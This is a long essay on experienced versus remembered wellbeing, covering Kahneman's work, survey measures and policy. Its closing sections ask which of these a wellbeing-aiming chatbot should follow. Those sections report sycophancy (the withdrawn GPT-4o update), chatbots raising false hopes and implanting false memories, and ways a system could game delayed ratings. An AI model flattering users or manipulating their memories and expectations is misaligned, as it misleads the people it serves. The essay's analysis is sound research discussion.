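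In *Thinking about Thinking*, from November 2011, he said that a definition of well-being that ignores people's goals is not tenable, but he thought it equally untenable to look only at satisfaction. If two people are equally satisfied with their lives, but one is almost always smiling and the other is mostly miserable, we can't ignore the difference.

In a 2018 interview with the newspaper Haaretz, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said he had gradually become convinced that "people don't want to be happy", in the sense of feeling good here and now. Instead, he said, "They want to be satisfied with their life." On Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, the same year, he said this was one of the reasons he had left the field. He had been interested in maximising experience, and that didn't seem to be what people were trying to do.

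A 2024 essay on Kahneman's legacy praises this willingness to change his mind and describes him as embracing life satisfaction. But he didn't go that far. In July 2022, he told the economist Jan-Emmanuel De Neve that his theory of well-being hadn't matched what people wanted for themselves, which he found extremely awkward. "I gave up on happiness as the solution," he said, but he had not adopted life evaluation in its place. He was "totally puzzled and baffled", and moved on to other work.

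His evidence about what people want came mainly from what predicts life satisfaction. He told De Neve that life satisfaction depends largely on conventional success, which many people aim for and use to judge one another, while day-to-day happiness depends more on spending time with people one likes. He was talking about long-term goals, but said that for short-term choices he prefers pleasant experiences like anyone else.

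Unemployment is an example of the difference. In 2010, Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed people felt about as good over a whole day as people with jobs. They enjoyed each activity less but didn't have to spend hours at work, which most people enjoy less than their free time. If an employed person rates eight hours of work at 3 and eight hours of leisure at 5, and an unemployed person rates all sixteen hours at 4, both average 4. Yet unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives, and many are desperate to find a job. Someone who went only by the average would have to conclude that they had little to gain from a job.

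Still, the preference for satisfaction isn't universal. When the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan and his colleagues asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics to choose, 60% preferred high life satisfaction and 40% preferred being happy from day to day. Dolan acknowledged that the students weren't a representative sample. But 40% is a large minority, and a policy aimed only at satisfaction would go against their preference.

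### What the spring-break study found

The best-known evidence that people choose by memory outside the laboratory comes from holidays. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students at the University of Illinois whose holidays lasted eight days on average. The students predicted their feelings about two weeks beforehand and again a few days before leaving. During the holiday, a pocket computer prompted them at seven random times a day to report how they felt and how much they were enjoying the break. They rated it from memory a few days after coming home and again about four weeks after the break.

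A week after that last rating, the students rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again. Wirtz and colleagues used a path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each measure predicts an outcome when the others are held constant. Only remembered experience predicted the wish to go again, and the students' predictions and their reports during the holiday added nothing. The result was the same when the researchers analysed overall enjoyment, positive feelings and negative feelings separately.

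Students who enjoyed the holiday more at the time also tended to remember it more fondly, so the experience still had an influence. But when experience and memory differed, the students' wishes matched their memory.

With only 41 students, a direct effect of experience could have been too small to detect. The researchers also measured a stated wish rather than a booking, and they asked students to answer knowing "what you now know", which is practically an instruction to consult their memories. On the other hand, the reports made during the holiday averaged dozens of answers, so they were much more reliable than a single rating from memory. If reliability were all that mattered, those reports should have predicted the students' wishes better.

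The study doesn't show that the students *wanted* good memories. A student who cared only about enjoying the next holiday would also have to go by memory, since she had no other record of the last one. Kahneman made the same point when he told De Neve that people who wanted to maximise their experience wouldn't know how. So the finding fits both a student who wants a satisfying story and one who wants a pleasant week but has a poor record of the last one. The second student would be glad to see the pocket computer's data.

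### Wanting to be satisfied, and wanting what satisfies

Even if people choose by their memories, it doesn't follow that they should, or that others should choose for them that way. The cold-water students also chose by memory. Dolan objected to Kahneman that people make many mistakes about what will make them feel good, which was one of the findings that drew him to happiness research. It would be odd to treat people's choices as the standard after finding that they choose badly.

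Kahneman's argument is stronger when it is about goals than when it is about satisfaction. In 2011 he said that people care about the satisfaction of their goals, and in 2018 that they want to be satisfied with their lives. These are different aims. A father whose daughter is ill wants her to recover. He will be satisfied if she does, but he wouldn't accept a pill that made him equally satisfied while she stayed ill. He values his satisfaction mostly as a response to something that has really happened.

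This also answers a worry in the 2024 essay that, if people's stories about their lives are what matters, a government could improve lives by manipulating those stories, whether or not they were true. People who want to have lived a good life want the story to be true, so a policy that fooled them would raise their score without giving them what they wanted.

So the argument gives us a good reason to listen to the remembering self about goals. We learn from the nurse's verdict that her work achieved something she cared about, which no record of her moods would show. The argument gives us less reason to trust her about how the years felt, and hardly any to trust a verdict based on false beliefs.

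### How stable is the verdict?

A person's judgement of their life has less authority if it would have been different an hour earlier. Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people asked about their life form a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind, rather than recalling a stored assessment, so the preceding question can change the answer. In a 1988 experiment by Strack, Martin and Schwarz, students' reported happiness with life had almost no correlation with how often they went on dates when the general question came first, but the correlation was .66 when the question about dating came first.

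Schwarz and Strack also point out that when people answer the same question twice within an hour, their answers correlate at no more than .60, and usually at about .40. Replication Index replies that this is normal for any single question, since each answer contains a lot of random error. Scales with several questions are much more reliable, with correlations above .80 over a month.

The two sets of figures fit together. If the answers to one question correlate at *r* with the answers to the same question later, a standard formula predicts that a scale of five such questions will correlate at

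5*r* / (1 + 4*r*)

When *r* is .50, this comes to .83. The random errors in the five answers largely cancel out. A passing mood would not cancel out, because it would affect all five answers given that day. If mood had a large effect, answers given a month apart would agree much less than they do. So a careful questionnaire gives a fairly stable verdict, although a single quick question does not.

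But a stable judgement can still be wrong. Wirtz and colleagues found that students' expectations of spring break influenced their memories of it, independently of how it had felt. The students also remembered more positive and more negative feeling than they had reported at the time, perhaps because they forgot the uneventful hours. In a 1997 study by Mitchell and colleagues, cyclists on a three-week tour of California complained of rain, exhaustion and dull companions along the way, then looked back on the trip much more fondly.

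Memories like these can keep people from learning. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that expectations, choices and memories tend to agree with each other, which obscures the lessons of experience. Someone who expects to love camping remembers loving it and books another trip. If asked again next year, they will give the same answer, even if they didn't enjoy the trip. Mitchell, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, suggested that this may be why people repeat past mistakes.

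A person's judgement of their life also depends on what they compare it with. In Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*, Kahneman connects life satisfaction to "social yardsticks", such as meeting expectations. A woman may therefore become less satisfied with her life because her sister has bought a bigger house. By Sumner's test, if she thinks, on reflection, that the house has nothing to do with how her own life is going, her drop in satisfaction doesn't represent her considered view.

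### A quick rating and an informed judgement

Most of these objections apply to quick ratings. When a patient gives a colonoscopy a 4 or a student gives Jen's life a 7, they answer in seconds, from a few impressions, and usually without considering how long anything lasted. Someone making an informed judgement would know how they had felt at the time and for how long, would know what the alternative was, and would have time to weigh these by their own values. If they gave a different answer the next day, they would have to work out why.

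The distinction matters most where the two differ. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial gave something like a quick rating, while people who see records of the two trials side by side almost always prefer the short one. Wirtz and colleagues, citing a later chapter by Kahneman, state that participants were still more willing to repeat the longer trial after the researchers explained the difference. If that is right, some of them may have valued something besides comfort. But the 1993 paper mentions an explanation only at the end of the experiment and doesn't describe any choice made after it, so we shouldn't rely too heavily on this claim.

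Jen's case shows that telling people how long a life lasted doesn't ensure that they take its length into account. The participants could see that one version of her life was five years longer, and some rated both versions, but the extra years still made her life look worse. They might have judged differently if the researchers had asked whether she should have wanted those years. An informed judge should be willing to answer that question as well as rate the life, and to explain any conflict between the answers.

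Researchers could easily extend the spring-break study in this way. After the students had said whether they would go again, the researchers could show them a graph of their own reports from the holiday and ask again. If a student changed her mind, that would show that she had been using her memory as a guide to enjoyment and that it had misled her. If she still wanted to go back after seeing that she had reported eight days of sunburn and bad sleep, that would show that she cared about something other than enjoyment.

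During a half-hour medical procedure, a doctor can easily record the pain every minute, and the patient's goals are simple enough that a later verdict adds little to the record. No such record exists for a nurse's thirty years on a cancer ward, and goals matter much more over a career, so her later verdict may be the best evidence anyone has. This is true even though she will have forgotten nearly all of the nights, and people can only approximate an informed judgement of a whole life.

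## Can both be counted in one measure?

A nurse looking back on thirty years of work can weigh her tiredness against what she achieved, but a government choosing between a bypass and a job scheme needs numbers to compare the effects on thousands of people. It can ask people how they feel, how they judge their lives, or both. The choice wouldn't matter if the answers nearly always agreed.

### How far apart the two are

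The most direct way to measure feelings is experience sampling, in which a phone or pocket computer prompts people at random moments to report how they feel. This is a lot of work for participants and researchers, so Kahneman and his colleagues developed a less demanding substitute, the day reconstruction method. Kahneman and Riis describe how people first divide the previous day into episodes in a short diary. For each episode, they note when it began and ended, where they were, what they were doing and with whom, and they rate several feelings from 0 to 6. Researchers can then weight each rating by the length of the episode, so people still have to remember the day but don't have to combine their feelings into an overall rating.

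In the Texas survey of working women, this method reproduced the daily ups and downs that experience sampling had found. Average enjoyment was 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone, and 2.15 when the women recorded only dealing with their boss.

The women's life satisfaction correlated at .38 with their feelings over the day, so the two measures share only about 14% of their variation. That understates the true link, because one day is a small sample of a life and a single survey answer contains a lot of random error. Kahneman estimated in a lecture, published as *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), that correcting for such errors might raise the correlation to .6, which would still leave nearly two thirds of the variation unshared.

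The two measures also respond to different things. Income correlated at .20 with the Texas women's life satisfaction but only .05 with their enjoyment of the day. Time pressure at work reduced their enjoyment of work more than their satisfaction with the job, so an employer who asked only about job satisfaction would underestimate how much time pressure affected the women while they worked.

Kahneman's lecture cites a 2006 study of colostomy, an operation that leaves patients emptying their bowel into a bag. Current patients, former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and healthy people reported almost the same moods. But the former patients remembered life with a colostomy as terrible. The researchers also asked how much of their lifespan people would give up to be in perfect health. Health economists use such answers to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count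 a year in poor health as only part of a year. Former patients marked down life with a colostomy by twice as much as current patients did.

### Does money improve both?

The best-known evidence that the two measures diverge concerns income. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. People rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt emotions such as happiness or worry the day before. Ratings on the ladder kept rising with income, but feelings improved only up to about $75,000 a year.

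The survey also showed how much other circumstances matter to each measure. In the table, a value of 1 represents the difference associated with high income, which corresponds to roughly a fourfold increase in income.

| | Positive feelings yesterday | Rating of life |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Caring for a relative or friend | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Headache | −4.45 | −0.78 |
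| Day spent alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

A headache has more than four times the effect of high income on people's feelings, but not on their ratings of their lives. Part of the contrast comes from the period the questions covered. Respondents reported both their headaches and their feelings for the previous day, and Kahneman and Deaton note that this may make headaches look more important.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. The study collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who answered "How do you feel right now?" on their phones using a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Each doubling of income was associated with about the same improvement in feelings, both above and below $80,000.

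The type of question could explain the disagreement. Someone who was content yesterday and someone who was overjoyed will both say yes when asked if they felt happy. Killingsworth points out that over 70% of the poorest people's answers in the earlier research were at the top of the scale for positive feelings, which left little room for richer people to score higher. Only 5.5% of answers on the continuous scale were at the top. But Killingsworth's participants were volunteers, whereas Gallup set out to survey the whole population.

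Kahneman, without Deaton, then worked on the problem with Killingsworth, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers acted as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalysed the phone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. In that group, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all, perhaps because money does little for grief or depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. They concluded that the Gallup questions had really measured unhappiness, and that the 2010 result had been wrongly extended to everyone.

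All these effects are small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. The data also compare different people at different incomes, so they don't show what a pay rise would do for any one person.

Other studies still disagree about whether income and daily feelings are linked. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites time-use studies in the United States and Germany that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. But Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, found that national income was linked to both feelings and life satisfaction in 33 European countries. Their questions had four possible answers instead of two but covered the past week, so people again had to sum up their feelings from memory.

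Income is therefore a weaker example of conflict between the two selves than it seemed in 2010. In Killingsworth's data, income correlated at .17 with life satisfaction and .09 with momentary feelings. A government that followed either measure would count higher incomes as an improvement, but one that followed satisfaction would give them more weight relative to pain or loneliness.

### The hybrid view

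In his 2007 lecture, Kahneman described what he called a hybrid model of well-being, in which feelings and life satisfaction both matter and neither can replace the other. He said there was "no obvious basis" for deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other. He also doubted that survey respondents could settle this by giving one overall answer, and left the choice to policymakers.

To measure experience, Kahneman proposed the U-index, the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest negative feeling is more intense than the strongest positive one. This compares a person's ratings only with each other, so it doesn't matter much if some people give high numbers to everything. The index averaged about 18% for American women and 14% for Danish women. About 10% of people accounted for close to 40% of the unpleasant time, so he suggested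 that a policy to reduce suffering should start with mental illness and chronic pain.

The simplest way to apply the hybrid view is to report the two measures separately, as Kahneman and Riis recommend. If a policy improves both, or improves one without harming the other, nobody has to weigh one measure against the other. But separate figures aren't enough to choose between a policy that makes people feel better and one that makes them more satisfied with their lives.

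Another way is to let the type of decision determine which measure comes first. Kahneman and Riis, for example, put feelings first when comparing nations, but not always in politics within a nation. A careers adviser could likewise put first how people later judge their working lives. But giving one measure strict priority means ignoring any loss on the other, however large. The adviser would have to recommend a job that made someone miserable every day if they would later judge their working life even slightly better for it. To avoid this, the adviser needs to limit how much misery is acceptable, and setting that limit requires comparing the two measures.

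### Choosing a weight

A combined index makes the comparison between experienced and remembered pleasure explicit. Suppose someone rates the pleasure of each hour of two evenings from 0 to 10, and we use the peak-end rule to estimate how they will remember each evening.

| | Hourly ratings | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening A | 6-6-6-6 | 6 | 6 |
| Evening B | 4-4-4-9 | 5.25 | 9 |

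If the average has weight *w* and the peak-end score has the rest, an evening's combined score is

*w* × average + (1 − *w*) × peak-end score

Evening A scores 6 whatever the weight. Evening B scores 9 − 3.75*w*, so A scores higher only if the average has more than 80% of the weight.

Even this threshold depends on the units, so we can't interpret a weight without knowing the scales it applies to. If we use total pleasure instead of the average, A scores 24 and B scores 21 on the experience side, and the threshold drops to 50%. With a weight of 60% on experience, switching from averages to totals changes the winner from B to A, even though the evenings are the same.

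The example also assumes that people remember evenings by their peak and end. Alaybek and colleagues found that the plain average is about as good a predictor. Someone who remembered evenings by their average would give B a score of 5.25, and A would score higher at any weight. An index should therefore use the score the person actually gives afterwards.

We cannot work out what the weight should be from data on feelings and memories. A correlation shows how closely two measures go together, not how much each is worth. Asking people which they prefer, as Dolan asked his students, shows how many prefer satisfaction but not how much happiness they would give up for it. People also take stock of their lives when they answer such a question, which may favour the remembering self.

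Working out the threshold can still be useful. People who give memory at least a quarter of the weight on the averages scale will all choose evening B, even if they disagree about the exact weight. If the last hour of B were a 7 instead of a 9, the threshold would be about 44%, and they would be more likely to disagree about the evening.

### Counting the same pleasure twice

A happy memory is also a pleasant experience, so a combined index can easily count its pleasure twice.

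Suppose that over the following year, remembering evening B gives as much pleasure as one hour at level 4, and remembering evening A gives none. B's total rises from 21 to 25, above A's 24. If we also give B extra credit for its high remembered score *because* good memories are enjoyable, we count those 4 points twice.

Double counting can also happen in the other direction, because people judge their lives partly by how they feel. Suppose a person's life satisfaction depends half on their feelings and half on whether they are achieving their goals. An index that weights feelings and satisfaction equally gives feelings 75% of the total weight, 50% directly and 25% through satisfaction. Using satisfaction alone would count feelings and goals equally.

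The remedy is to count the pleasure of remembering as part of later feelings, and to count the person's judgement only for things not reflected in feelings, such as whether they achieved what they cared about. This is hard with a life satisfaction question, because the answer mixes the two. Asking people whether what they do is worthwhile may come closer, although a good mood may raise those answers too.

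### What governments measure

In its updated guidelines on measuring subjective well-being, the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, distinguishes how people judge their lives, how they feel, and whether they find their lives meaningful. It says that each of these has value in itself and that surveys should ideally measure all three. But most surveys have room for only a few questions, and the OECD recommends these:

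1. How satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?
2. To what extent do you feel the things you do in your life are worthwhile?
3. Over the past seven days, how would you rate your pain on average?

People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10. If a survey has room for only one, it should be the question on life satisfaction, which 89% of OECD countries already measure.

In the 2013 edition of the guidelines, this short list included three questions about how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The OECD still considers these questions valid but has moved them to a longer, optional set. It says they work only in very large surveys, because one day may be unusual for any particular person. It chose pain as one feeling that a single question can measure well, but says that pain does not represent feelings in general.

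The experiencing self therefore has a smaller place in the short list than before. Even to answer the pain question, people must average a whole week from memory, which the day reconstruction method was designed to avoid. For feelings, the OECD describes time-use diaries as the gold standard and suggests having people rate each activity from −3 to +3. Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues (2024) had recommended shortened day reconstruction diaries in *Measuring affective components of subjective well-being*, a paper written for the update.

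The UK Treasury goes further and puts a price on life satisfaction. *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021), by MacLennan, Stead and Little, sets out the method. One extra point of life satisfaction for one person for one year is a WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. According to *Measuring life satisfaction*, by the housing charity HACT, the standard value of a WELLBY is £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury accounts for duration by multiplying by years, but the score it multiplies still comes from the remembering self.

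| Measure | Source of the overall score | Self it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Researchers combine reports made on the spot | Experiencing |
| Day reconstruction or time-use diary | Researchers combine ratings of recent episodes | Mostly experiencing |
| Questions about yesterday's feelings | The person sums up one day | Experiencing, less directly |
| Average pain over seven days | The person sums up a week | Both |
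| Life satisfaction | The person judges their life | Remembering |
| WELLBY | Economists multiply life satisfaction by years | Remembering |

The choice of measure can decide which projects a government pays for. The Scottish Government has used the Treasury's method to value moving people from unemployment into work, a change associated with higher life satisfaction even after accounting for income. If a job scheme raised the satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for a year, the gain would be 50 WELLBYs, worth £650,000. But the scheme might have no value at all on a measure of daily feelings, if Knabe and colleagues are right that unemployed people feel no worse over a whole day than employed people.

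A bypass could have the opposite problem. If it let a driver spend half an hour with friends instead of commuting alone, the Texas figures suggest that enjoyment would rise by 1.7 points out of 6 for that half hour, but by only about 0.05 points averaged over sixteen waking hours. The driver could record the better half hour in a diary, but would probably give the same answer as before when asked about life as a whole.

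## Which should an AI system that aims at people's wellbeing follow?

A government may survey people about their wellbeing once a year, but a company that runs a chatbot gets reactions from its users all day and can train the next version to get more favorable reactions. If people react well to flattery, this training will produce more flattery. The choice of measure therefore matters more for a chatbot than for a survey, because it affects how the chatbot treats people as well as how anyone scores the result.

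### What present systems learn from

Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained first to continue text and then to answer people. In the best-known method for the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company uses its predictions as the reward when training the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that companies now often add artificial training data based on a set of principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

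Companies also learn from their users. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests a new model on a small group, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Researchers also collect ratings of whole conversations and survey users some weeks later.

| Signal | When it comes | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a message | Usually seconds after reading | A quick verdict, close to the moment |
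| Comparison of finished answers | Straight after reading them | A fresh memory, often a hired rater's |
| Continued use | During the conversation and for weeks after | A choice, so decision utility |
| Rating of a conversation | Within minutes | A fresh memory |
| Survey | Days or weeks later | A later judgement, or how the person is now |

None of these is a direct record of moment utility. Even a thumbs-up shows approval of a message, and someone can approve of a reply that made her wince. The hired rater will never act on the advice, so its results can't affect the rating. Continued use shows only what people choose, which was a poor guide to experience in the case of the man with two toasters. What a survey records depends on its wording. Answers to "Did the advice help?" are judgements of the past, while a mood questionnaire records how the person has been feeling, whatever the cause.

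Direct tests of whether people rate a conversation by its peak and its end are hard to find. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. In that study, 334 people had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on set topics, from gratitude to depression, while 193 others wrote journal entries on the same topics. After each conversation or entry, people rated from 0 to 100 how happy they were at that moment. The chatbot group was happier after nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was largest for unpleasant ones.

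The researchers then used a language model to score the tone of each message that participants wrote, and tested how far departures from the expected tone predicted happiness afterwards. The first message had a weight of 2.20, the last 0.97 and the average of those in between 0.55, which was small enough to be due to chance. Participants wrote the first message before the chatbot had replied, so its weight largely reflects the topic. The analysis doesn't test the peak-end rule for conversations, because it didn't include a peak and people were rating their own happiness, not the conversation.

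Timing also weakens the comparison with journaling. Each journal entry took about a minute, so those participants rated their happiness a minute after starting to think about, say, a time when they felt very low. The chatbot group gave their ratings after about five minutes, when some of the sadness may have worn off.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update four days later because the model was endorsing harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Researchers call such unjustified agreement or praise sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

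In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. The update also included several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, and the company thought that the ratings and these changes together may have led the model to flatter users.

Flattery doesn't even reliably please the experiencing self. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a user who begged for the flattery to stop after ChatGPT praised them for saying something "deep as hell". A compliment that is pleasant the first time may be irritating the fiftieth, but a method that scores messages one at a time can reward each compliment as if it were the first. The update may therefore have failed by the standard of total moment utility as well as by later judgement.

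OpenAI then promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", as quoted in MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Long-term satisfaction could mean how people felt over a month, how they judge the month when it ends, or whether they are still using the product. Continued use can rise even as people feel worse.

### Mood today and wellbeing weeks later

Two large British trials compared immediate reactions with later wellbeing. In the first, 2,302 adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Participants filled in wellbeing questionnaires before the conversation, straight afterwards and two to three weeks later.

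About 75% of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice. Right after the conversation, their wellbeing was slightly lower than the control group's, by 0.09 on a scale combining the questionnaires. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance.

A company that trained its chatbot on people's mood right after a conversation would thus have a reason to steer them from their problems to their hobbies. People who had discussed their problems did no better in the later survey than those who had discussed their hobbies. The trial supports the claim that immediate mood is a poor guide to lasting benefit, but not the claim that the discomfort was useful. A single 20-minute conversation may be too little to change anyone's wellbeing for weeks, and later models may give better advice.

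Luettgau and colleagues also asked people at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was just as large in the group that had only talked about hobbies. People who followed advice also improved more on the questionnaires, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. A later rating of advice is therefore weak evidence of what the advice did.

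The second trial lasted long enough to show how reactions change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants reported their mood before and after each conversation and rated how engaging the chatbot was.

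At first, the warm versions scored 11 points out of 100 higher than the cold ones for being engaging. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. The warm versions also improved mood by about 2.5 points more, but this advantage shrank over the month. People became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. By the end of the month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

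Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, and both rose for another 45%. The researchers estimate that talking about personal matters with a warm version of the chatbot, compared with discussing politics with a cold one, was associated with one extra case of rising wanting and falling liking for every 11 people. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary sadness about an ending.

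Continued use is the most convenient signal for training an AI system. But if people return to something they enjoy less and less, their continued use measures neither how they feel nor how they judge the experience. A company that trains for it is following decision utility, the value inferred from people's choices, which can differ from the evaluations of both the experiencing and the remembering self.

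*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, reviews several other experiments on how people's relationships are affected. It reports that Cheng and colleagues found flattering advice can make people less inclined to act considerately towards others, and that Ibrahim and colleagues found longer exposure to it can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives. A rating from the user alone would miss the first effect, since the harm falls partly on someone else.

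### High ratings and later regret

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for regret in real conversations. Its researchers used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or to actions against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

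In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, exchanges with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when the text suggested that people had already acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

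The study compares one group of conversations with another and doesn't follow individuals over time, so it doesn't show that the same people liked a conversation and later regretted it. People who press a rating button may also differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people readily approve of a conversation before they experience its consequences.

The exception matters more to the choice between the selves. People who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, continued to rate their conversations favourably, even though some had lost money or ended relationships. They might give the same high rating a month later because they would still believe what the chatbot had confirmed, so people need correct information as well as time to make a sound later judgement.

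### Training on simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the person giving feedback learns how things turned out. Their chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see all the features of a product. Shoppers scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, their score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who paid $800 when they could have paid $600 scored 0.75.

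Suppose that a television's description leaves out its resolution, that there is a 30% chance it is good enough, and that the shopper would score 0.75 if it is. Buying it has an expected score of

0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.475

so the shopper should keep looking. If the chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90%, the score she expects rises to 0.575. Her rating at the end of the conversation will reflect that hope, and training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising it. Once she has switched the television on, her earlier hopes make no difference to what she finds.

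Letting real people make bad purchases would be slow and hard to justify, so the researchers had a language model simulate the purchase and its outcome. A simulated shopper then rated the chatbot in light of that outcome. The simulation could be wrong about televisions, but its predictions didn't depend on what the chatbot had written, so the chatbot couldn't improve its score by influencing them.

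The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
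| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two groups were about equally satisfied at the end of the conversation, so a company looking only at the first row would have no reason to prefer either chatbot.

The shopping experiment is good evidence for feedback that comes after the facts, but it doesn't favour the remembering self in general. The shoppers changed their ratings because of information that happened to come with the delay, whereas the cold-water students had only their memories to go on. Facts about a television are also much easier to simulate than how someone will feel about a divorce in three years.

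### How each target goes wrong

A system that maximises how people feel during a conversation has an incentive to flatter them and avoid painful subjects. That objection applies to maximising the next moment, but someone who counts every moment of a life would also count the lonely evenings that follow from bad advice, and could accept ten painful minutes to prevent them. However, this would require a record of how a person feels throughout life, which nobody has.

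In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest how someone might start to build a record of people's feelings from moment to moment. They propose a large collection of emotional events, drawn from experience sampling and virtual reality, that would link people's feelings to their goals and actions and to what happened next. They also review systems that estimate emotion from faces, voices, heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. Faces and voices are unreliable because people can hide their feelings. Bodily signals such as heart rate are harder to control, but recording them takes special devices, some of them wearable. A complete record would mean watching someone all day for years, which many people would hate and which could make the moments being recorded worse.

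Wellbeing also changes slowly while AI systems adjust quickly, as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI*. By the time a period of loneliness shows up in the data, a company may have changed its chatbot several times, which makes it hard to tell which version did the harm. The company then ends up using how people feel during a conversation, which it can measure quickly, in place of the sum of their feelings over time.

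A system that maximises remembered wellbeing has different shortcuts. It can save its warmest words for the end of a conversation, or cut an activity short at its best point. It might add mild discomfort to soften the memory of something worse, as the doctors did in the Toronto colonoscopy trial. Training can produce these tricks without anyone programming them, if they raise the ratings people give later.

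The doctors in Toronto had no further influence on the memory once the patient went home, but a chatbot can keep influencing a memory by bringing the event up again and retelling it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 200 people watch a video of a crime and then answer questions, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a chatbot based on a language model formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the questions in a survey. A week later, the number had not fallen.

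Edited pictures can also distort people's memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed people ordinary photographs, then later showed some of these people versions that AI had edited and turned into short videos. That group had about twice as many false recollections as people who saw the original photographs again. An assistant that picks, improves and animates someone's holiday photographs could also create false memories without anyone intending it.

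Both experiments tested memory for facts, such as what was in a scene, so they don't show that a chatbot can make someone remember a dull fortnight as enjoyable. But memories of enjoyment are hardly less open to distortion, since the students' expectations affected how they remembered spring break. A system that is rewarded for how someone remembers their experiences shouldn't also have the job of managing those memories.

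Delayed judgements are harder to game, but a chatbot could still do it. It could lower someone's expectations until a mediocre outcome looks good, or talk them out of a justified regret. It could also encourage only safe choices, because someone who never starts a business can't regret having started it. The more time someone spends with the chatbot, the more it influences how they judge its work.

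### Painful physiotherapy

Suppose an AI coach guides a woman through exercises after a knee operation. They take 30 minutes a day for six weeks, at an average pain of 4 out of 10. Without them, she would have an ache of 1 out of 10 for two hours a day, perhaps for years. Multiplying pain intensity by minutes gives 120 a day for both the exercises and the ache. The exercises therefore cause as much total pain as six weeks of aching, and any aching they prevent after that is a gain.

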